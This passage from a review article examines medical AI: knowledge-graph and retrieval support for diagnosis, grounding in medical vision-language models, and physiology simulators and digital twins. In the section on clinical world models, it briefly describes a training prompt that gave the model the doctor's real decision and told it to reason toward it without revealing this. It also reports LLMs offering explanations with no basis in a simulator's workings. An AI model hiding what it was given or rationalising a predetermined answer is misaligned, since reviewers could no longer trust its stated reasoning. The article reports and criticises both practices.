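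A graph built from the patient's own record could help in some of these cases. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that uses one to check generated text against evidence about the patient. If an ultrasound report from ten years ago mentioned the horseshoe kidney, a checker like this could find the contradiction. *Medical Graph RAG* (2024) links the contents of a user's documents to medical papers and dictionary definitions, so a reader can trace a statement to its sources. Neither approach helps if nobody has noticed the fused kidney, and both could repeat a mistake in the record.

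### DeepRare and rare diseases

Stored knowledge is well suited to diagnosing rare diseases, because there are more than 7,000 and no doctor can know them all. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRare, an agent that combines an LLM with more than 40 tools and sources. DeepRare converts the patient's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormalities, then searches for relevant papers and similar patients. It also runs older diagnostic programs.

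The LLM drafts a list of diseases from this material. DeepRare matches each one to a catalogue of rare diseases, looks up more information about it and reconsiders whether it fits. If it rules out every disease, it starts the process again. The LLM still has access to the original notes, because converting them into standard terms can lose details such as the order in which symptoms appeared.

On five public sets of cases, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first 26% of the time alone and 55% of the time as part of DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 27% to 57%. Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. On 163 hospital cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 64.4% of the time and the doctors averaged 54.6%. The doctors could use search engines, but like DeepRare they received only a list of standard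 terms and couldn't examine or question the patient as they could in a clinic.

These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the stored knowledge contributed, because DeepRare also searches the web, compares patients with earlier cases and has the LLM recheck its answer. Some of the public cases come from published papers, so a web search could find a patient's own case report unless the system excludes it. Results also varied widely between sets of cases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 78% of a set of 40 cases from research papers, but in only 29% of those from a Boston hospital's records.

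LLMs without this kind of support have a mixed record on rare diseases. They beat two older programs in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs still lagged behind established programs for diagnosing these diseases.

Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare had left the correct disease out of its top five, and sorted them by type of failure.

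| Type of failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Gave too much or too little weight to a finding | 41.0% |
| Confused two diseases that look alike | 38.5% |
| Named a different but related disease | 15.5% |
| Got a fact wrong | 2.5% |
| Misused a retrieved source | 2.5% |

Only 5% of these failures involved a false fact or a misused source, so giving DeepRare more facts of the same kind would probably fix few of them. In one type of mistake, it gave too much weight to a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which is much more specific. INTERNIST-1 used a number to record how strongly each finding suggests each disease, whereas many modern graphs record only that the two are related.

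### Tests with the graph switched off

The best way to measure what a graph adds is to give the same model the same questions with and without it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did this using MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and questions about drugs and diseases they had invented. The researchers put the invented facts in the graph, but the models couldn't have learned them in training.

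| | MedQA, model alone | MedQA, with graph | Invented facts, model alone | Invented facts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

The graph made no clear difference on MedQA but a very large one on questions about the invented facts, where guessing would score 25%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model hasn't learned the decisive fact and can't work it out. They appear to work for the company that makes the graph software they tested, so they had little reason to want the MedQA result.

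Their explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4.1 nano, which got more than a quarter of the MedQA questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4.1 nano may have contained the relevant facts but failed to apply them, or PrimeKG may have lacked the facts the questions required, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The questions about invented facts were also very easy once the fact was available. A simple program with no LLM got them all right by looking up the answers. In a further test with 40 invented facts, putting the source text in the prompt and storing the facts in a graph both scored 100%. The graph didn't make the answers more accurate, but it halved the number of LLM calls and recorded where each fact came from.

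Su and colleagues found a similar pattern with KGARevion, which has an LLM write out relevant facts from memory and then checks them. The system improved accuracy by 6% to 7% with two small Llama models, but by only 2% with GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over seven sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.9% on its own. Using the facts it had written without checking them lowered the score to 49.4%, while checking them, rewriting the rejected ones and checking again raised it to 58.3%. The checker is itself an LLM trained on the graph, so it can also be wrong. Three of the seven sets came from a collection built on PrimeKG, which probably favoured KGARevion, but the system also improved accuracy on the other four.

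Graphs seem to help more when a system has to gather information as it goes. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini ranked the correct disease first in 14.2% of simulated conversations without a graph and 21.8% with one. That is a relative increase of about half, but the top-ranked disease was still wrong in nearly four out of five conversations.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) used random passages to control for prompt length. On 200 cases, one model was right 63% of the time with no retrieved material, 64% with random passages, 67% with a keyword search and 75.5% with the researchers' own method. The improvement therefore came from what the passages contained, not from having a longer prompt. The same model gave its diagnosis too early in 47% of cases without the retrieved knowledge and in 15% with it.

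A graph may therefore be a useful reminder of what else to check, even if the model already knows the facts in it. In *MedKGI*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use a graph to choose the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. They report that this made conversations 30% more efficient on average and matched the accuracy of the best existing systems.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

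Most systems in use retrieve passages of text instead of graph entries. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of this process for 200 questions. Half were real patient questions and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a search tool supplied 16 passages from sources such as research papers, guidelines and textbooks.

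Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about three or four per question. Together, they supported a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages and Llama 3.1 8B used just over a quarter, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. With retrieval, the answers were up to 6% less factually accurate and 5% less complete than without it.

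Some of these problems have simple fixes. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query raised Llama's accuracy by 12% on one set of exam questions and 8.2% on another, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text. The experts also agreed only moderately about whether individual statements were factually correct. However, each expert judged all the models' answers to a question, which makes the comparison between models more reliable.

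Graphs can cause the same problem. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) tested ways of connecting a patient's data to a graph. On data from an Alzheimer's disease study, the model did worse with a fixed packet of relations than with none, even though the packet usually contained the relations it needed. When the model searched the graph itself, it did well if the answer was one link away. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell to 67% at two links and 59% at three, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

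It is still disputed whether commercial tools built on medical literature beat general-purpose models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools designed for clinicians, and found that the general-purpose models performed better. For the version that Nature Medicine published in June 2026, 12 physicians also rated answers to 100 real clinical questions, and they rated the general-purpose models higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, but the researchers stand by the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused them of an undisclosed conflict of interest and argued that the general-purpose models had seen the exam questions in training.

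*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite, with physicians rating OpenEvidence more accurate and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. But Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians. Each study's choice of real questions may also have favoured one side, since one study took them from a hospital's version of ChatGPT and the other from OpenEvidence. Neither study compared the same model with and without retrieval, so they can't show whether retrieval itself helps.

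### Facts about people and facts about a patient

A graph can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about an individual. In the version of the smoker's case where he takes steroids, an LLM might reason that pneumonia usually causes fever, he has no fever, and so he is unlikely to have pneumonia. The graph supports the first claim and his record supports the second, so checking each claim separately would miss the mistake. To find it, the system would also have to follow the link showing that steroids can suppress fever, and combine it with the other facts.

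Upkeep also remains a problem. Researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, according to figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, and a graph that nobody updates will lack them. Guidelines change too, so an entry that was once correct can become dangerous.

As LLMs learn more, a graph will have fewer established facts to supply. Even recent facts may add less than expected. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs the FDA approved in 2026, the models picked the right drug about 84% of the time without looking anything up, partly because drug names contain clues. For example, a name ending in "-penem" indicates a type of antibiotic. Retrieval should remain useful for information that a model can't have learned or guessed, such as a patient's latest blood test or which antibiotics still work against the bacteria in a particular hospital.

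Retrieved sources could also make a doctor's check faster, because she can open the paper behind a claim instead of searching for it. Ten specialists judged that about 95% of DeepRare's references were reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. Some of the others were invented web addresses, and some were sources about the wrong disease, cited because DeepRare had already made the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who opens a source of the second kind could find a genuine paper that accurately describes a disease her patient doesn't have. The specialists rated the references themselves, so their ratings don't show whether references help doctors notice a wrong diagnosis or make it more convincing.

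## Training models on location and on how the body works

A knowledge graph can store the fact that people usually have two kidneys, but it can't show a model where a particular patient's kidneys are, so researchers are training models to locate what they describe. It also can't work out what will happen to the patient's blood pressure if his heart weakens. For that, researchers are using simulators that calculate how the body behaves.

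### Measuring whether a model found the right place

Researchers often test location by asking a model to draw a box around a structure and comparing it with an expert's box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Suppose the correct box around a kidney is 6 cm wide and 10 cm tall, and the model draws a box of the same size 3 cm too far left. The boxes share 30 cm² and together cover 90 cm², so the IoU is 0.33. A box that is too big also scores lower. One that contains the whole kidney but has four times the area of the correct box scores 0.25.

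In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (VQA is visual question answering), Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver". Average IoU (intersection over union, a measure of overlap with the correct region) ranged from 0.05 for MedGemma 4B to 0.24 for GPT-5.5. Always drawing the same box in the centre, without looking at the image, would score 0.10.

GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of the targets and 0.06 on the smallest quarter. When the target was a small lesion, models often drew a box around a whole organ. Some models also chose the wrong side. In 56 requests that named a side, GPT-5.1 put its box in the wrong half of the image 42 times, while GPT-5.5 never did. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 probably used the image's left and right instead of the patient's.

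### Cropping to the right place made answers worse

If models give wrong answers because they use the wrong part of an image, showing them only the right part should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on 589 questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes by cropping each image to the expert's box. The table shows accuracy on the questions with yes-or-no or one-word answers.

| | Whole image | Cropped to the correct box |
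|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

Chen and colleagues think this happens because cropping removes context. A cropped image of one kidney doesn't show which side of the body it is on or whether it is larger than the other kidney. They conclude that cropping to better boxes wouldn't solve the problem, and that models need a way to focus on a region without losing the rest of the image.

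This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A cropped scan looks unlike most of the images in a model's training data, which could lower accuracy by itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying how much of the surroundings the crop includes. Some of their questions were also about position, and a tight crop can make those impossible to answer, however capable the model is.

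The result is compatible with HuatuoGPT-Vision's improvement when researchers hid parts of a scan, because the model had already processed the whole image before they hid anything.

### Marking the region without cropping

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on five sets of medical image questions. Reasoning lowered the average accuracy of each of the seven models tested. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.1% to 67.0%, and Hulu-Med, a medical model, fell from 76.4% to 62.1%.

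Researchers suggest that a model reasoning in steps first describes the image in words, then relies increasingly on that description instead of the image. If it starts by describing a shadow as fluid, the later steps may all be about fluid. Blurring the images hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones, which fits this explanation.

Wu and colleagues then tested four of the models on SLAKE, the question set that Chen and colleagues used, with the coordinates of the correct box added to the prompt and the image left whole. This raised the step-by-step accuracy of InternVL3-8B from 68.7% to 75.7%. A good written description of the image raised it to 80.0%, and the box and description together raised it to 85.3%, about the same as the accuracy of direct answers with the same help. Incorrect boxes and descriptions made the models less accurate.

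The gain from descriptions is hard to interpret because a good description can contain the answer. The gain from boxes is better evidence that the model had trouble finding the right place. It also suggests that pointing to a region works better than cropping to it, but nobody has compared the two on the same model.

If a doctor in a hospital has to draw the box, she does part of the work that the model was meant to save her. A segmentation tool could draw it instead, but a tool that mislabels a horseshoe kidney would pass its mistake on to the VLM.

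### Training on expert outlines

Another option is to teach the model to find the region itself. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on medical questions. In one, about 15% of the training examples asked for a box around the region and gave the correct one. In another, they shuffled the boxes, so the model could learn to produce a box but not where to put it.

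| Training | IoU | Accuracy on short-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 64.6% |
| Answers only | No boxes produced | 77.1% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 79.7% |
| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 78.4% |

Training on answers alone made the model more accurate but left it unable to draw a box when asked. Adding correct boxes to the training fixed this. On images not used in training, the model's boxes had an IoU (a measure of overlap with the correct boxes) of 0.36, higher than GPT-5.5's. The added training didn't make the answers worse, but it didn't clearly improve them either. A reviewer would have a location to check, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer.

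One obstacle to this kind of training is a shortage of images that have both precise outlines and full descriptions. Hospitals have many written reports that don't mark where each finding is, and researchers have many outlined images with labels of only a word or two. To create examples with both, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, converted expert outlines from eight public datasets into boxes and had a VLM write a phrase describing one or more of the boxed regions. Simple rules then rejected phrases that didn't match the outline, such as "large" for a small region or "left" for one on the right, and another VLM checked whether the image supported the phrase.

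This produced 35,480 examples. When three trained annotators reviewed test examples, a majority accepted 78% of them. Most of the rejected phrases were ambiguous, often because they could describe several similar cells in a microscope image.

Training on these examples greatly improved most models' ability to find what a phrase described. MedGemma 27B's score rose from 22% to 81% on ultrasound images of a baby's head and the mother's pubic bone, and from 3% to 39% on chest CT scans from COVID-19 patients. Models also learned more from detailed phrases than from simple labels. In a harder ultrasound test, a model had to locate two targets correctly in the same image. InternVL3.5 succeeded 11% of the time before training, 15% after training on labels and 79% after training on phrases. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B, which succeeded 45% of the time with labels and 54% with phrases.

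Zhang and colleagues tested how well models locate anatomy, not how well they diagnose, and didn't include unusual anatomy. A model could do well on the ultrasound images partly by learning where a baby's head usually appears. Training on outlines of mostly typical bodies might even strengthen the bias toward typical anatomy that made models miss fused kidneys. Adding outlines of rare variants might prevent this, as extra examples of unusual spines did for the tool that labels vertebrae.

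In *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*, Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026) gave models extra versions of each training image instead of boxes. Some versions had organs and other regions shaded in one or more colours, and others had the background removed. The model trained on the original image and two of these versions, but needed only the original after training.

The largest overall gain Farooq and colleagues report is for SmolVLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on a set of radiology questions rose 6.2 percentage points, from 55.4% to 61.6%. Much of this may have come from changes they also made to the training objective and to how the model condenses an image. With the extra images alone, accuracy was 57.3%. They didn't report results for the other changes without the extra images, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Across the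 models they analysed, gains were larger on questions about position (3.6% to 6.1%) than on questions about which structures were present (2.8% to 4.7%), as expected if the shading taught the models about location.

### Rewarding answers that change with the image

A model can learn where organs are and still answer from the wording of a question rather than the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tried to discourage this by training a model called CORAL on pairs of very similar images with different recorded answers. CORAL earned one point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when the other image replaced the original. A model that gave the most likely answer whatever the image showed would never earn the extra half point.

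The researchers compared CORAL with the model they had started from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct with the image scrambled | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer with real and scrambled images | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with it scrambled | 14.0% | 6.0% |

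Zafar and colleagues emphasize the first and last rows, where the improvements are statistically significant. But the model changed its answers less often, which would have lowered the figure in the last row to about 9% even if harmful changes had stayed the same share of all changes.

The other rows are less encouraging. CORAL's accuracy rose more without an image than with one, so the gap between the two shrank from 22 percentage points to 12.5. It also kept the same answer for 70% of images after they were scrambled, which Zafar and colleagues describe as unfavourable. CORAL may have become better at telling similar scans apart, but the results don't show that it relies more on the image overall.

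The choice of image pairs could be part of the problem. The two recorded answers may belong to different questions, so the original question could have the same correct answer for both images. The images in some pairs were also nearly identical. Rewarding a changed answer in these cases would teach the model to change its answer for no good reason. A stricter reward would require the model to answer the same question correctly for both images.

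### Using equations to test a diagnosis

Unlike these methods, a physiology simulator predicts what a disease or treatment will do. It uses equations for quantities such as pressure, blood flow and oxygen. To test a diagnosis, software can add the suspected fault to the equations, run them and compare the results with the patient's measurements. People often call a simulator matched to one patient a digital twin.

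Suppose the smoker's pneumonia gets worse and his average blood pressure falls from 90 to 54 mmHg. The infection may have relaxed his blood vessels, or a heart attack may have weakened his heart. A very simple model of the circulation is

pressure = blood flow × resistance of the vessels

The table applies it to both possibilities, using invented numbers. Flow is in litres per minute.

| | Flow | Resistance | Predicted pressure |
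|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Relaxed vessels | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| Weakened heart | 3 | 18 | 54 |

Both faults explain the low pressure, so measuring it again won't distinguish them. But they predict very different flows, which an ultrasound scan of the heart can estimate. A result near 6 would favour relaxed vessels. So the simulator has identified a useful test as well as checked the diagnosis. It can also estimate a treatment's effect without data from similar patients.

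A realistic simulator has many more numbers to set, and different combinations can fit the same measurements equally well. *Challenges and opportunities for digital twins in precision medicine* calls this parameter indeterminacy and argues that building in known biological mechanisms can reduce it. Someone has to get the causes right first, as with software that ranks diseases by what they explain. If the equations can't represent the patient's disease, the simulator can't identify it.

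Kitware's *Building Medical Digital Twins with Pulse* describes an open-source simulator of the whole body. Researchers compared its predictions with the records of critically ill sepsis patients and found specific discrepancies. So when a simulation doesn't match a patient, either the diagnosis or the simulator could be wrong.

### Heart models in real patients

Heart models have the most clinical evidence of the digital twins discussed here. In ventricular tachycardia, an electrical wave short-circuits in the heart's lower chambers and makes them beat dangerously fast. Doctors can treat it with ablation, threading a catheter into the heart to burn the tissue responsible, but finding that tissue can take hours.

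*AI in the EP lab* explains how software builds a heart twin. The software starts with a CT or MRI scan, outlines the chambers and any scars, and divides the heart into a three-dimensional mesh. It then sets how electrical signals travel through each part. Doctors can trigger virtual heartbeats to see which circuits could keep the fast rhythm going and where a burn might stop it.

In *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance*, researchers simulated the heart tracing that each possible circuit would produce and compared it with the patient's recordings. This is very close to testing a diagnosis by setting a fault in a model and running its equations. The best match depended on how they reconstructed the scar from the scan, so they ran several versions and combined the results into one map of ablation targets. A simulator with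 excellent equations can still go wrong if a person or program misreads the image.

Doctors have also used heart twins to guide treatment. Natalia Trayanova, whose laboratory develops them, told the San Mateo Daily Journal, "We treat the twin before we treat the patient." In her team's trial, doctors could no longer trigger the abnormal rhythm in any of the ten patients at the end of the procedure, according to Epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026). The rhythm returns in about 40% of patients after standard treatment, but a study of ten people at one centre can't show that the twin lowers this rate.

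A larger randomized trial, InEurHeart, took place at 14 European centres. IHU Liryc (2026), a French heart-rhythm institute, reports that using a "digital twin" based on CT scans made procedures shorter and less complex. But "digital twin" can also mean a detailed map of the heart without any simulation, so this result isn't necessarily evidence that simulation helps.

In both trials, doctors already knew that the patients had ventricular tachycardia. The models helped them plan treatment, but the trials don't show that a twin can diagnose someone with an unexplained symptom.

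Speed is another obstacle. *Computational Analysis of Disease Progression in Pediatric Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* (2025) reports that automation cut the time to fit a blood-flow model to one child from 1–2 weeks to 2–4 days. That may be fast enough for a chronic disease, but the smoker with falling blood pressure needs an answer in minutes.

### Joining simulators to language models

LLMs could make simulators easier to build and use. In *Learning Cardiac Electrophysiology Digital Twins Through Agentic Discovery of Hybrid Structure*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to assemble models of the heart's electrical activity. Their system, LEADS, chooses an established equation for how heart muscle fires and recovers, and a neural network for how the signal spreads. Other software fits the model to the data, and the LLM uses the remaining errors to decide what to change.

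On data from three simulated hearts, LEADS identified the correct equation each time, even though the researchers had hidden the equations' names. An earlier system that let an LLM write any code didn't produce a heartbeat. The real data were 20 recordings from an animal experiment. On these, LEADS had an average timing error of 5.52, slightly better than the best hybrid model designed by people (5.64). A purely physical model had an error of 3.42 with a well-chosen equation, but 13.08 with a badly chosen one. LEADS is therefore a promising way to automate the difficult choice of equation, but its accuracy in patients is unknown.

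A good fit doesn't prove that the equations are right. In the blood pressure example, a weak heart and relaxed vessels both gave a pressure of 54. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026), which also uses an LLM to propose equations, warns that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a model of a mechanism when clinical data are sparse and noisy.

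Other researchers use LLMs as the simulator. *Organ-Agents* (2025) describes LLM-based agents that simulate nine body systems, including the heart and kidneys, after training on the records of about 15,000 patients. The system can simulate what might have happened if a sepsis patient had received fluids differently. But it learned from records instead of starting with known equations, so it could repeat the mistake of the model that treated asthma as protective. *Physiology as Topology* (2026) points out that Organ-Agents' knowledge of physiology is in its weights. The paper's own system, PhysioCircuit, links organs through named mechanisms that a user can delete, reverse or delay, which would make it much easier to introduce a suspected fault into the simulation.

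An LLM can also consult a simulator before it makes a decision. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), the LLM proposes a treatment and receives a prediction of how the patient would respond, which it can use to check its reasoning and revise its plan. However, one of the prompts used to create training examples includes the doctor's actual decision and an instruction to reason towards that decision without mentioning having seen it. A model trained on such examples may learn to justify a decision convincingly instead of learning how to reach one.

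Explanations of a simulator's results can be unreliable too. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, finds that LLMs often give plausible explanations that have no basis in how the simulator works. To prevent this, it requires every claim to be tied to the simulator's structure, a record of the run, or scientific evidence. For the smoker, software could then reject the claim "his heart is weak" if the simulated heart was pumping normally.

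### Could these methods reduce human review?

None of these studies tested whether doctors could safely check fewer cases. The image studies scored the models' boxes and answers, and the heart trials left doctors in charge of every procedure. Most work joining simulators to LLMs is still at the demonstration stage. Catalan News' *Barcelona hospital to create virtual patient replicas to predict disease progression* (2026) reports on a planned project with technology companies that has no patient results.

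These methods could save work most directly by improving handovers. Software could compare a VLM's report with a segmentation tool's outlines, and it could also hand over a case if no disease on the differential diagnosis reproduced the patient's measurements in a simulator. *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing LLMs in a simulated hospital where each decision changes what happens next. This could reveal some dangerous failures before a trial with patients, but only those the simulation can represent.

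Boxes could also make each check faster, since a doctor can quickly see that a model has marked the wrong kidney. But they might make a wrong answer more convincing, as detailed explanations did for radiologists reading chest scans. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors wrong answers with and without boxes and count how many the doctors catch.
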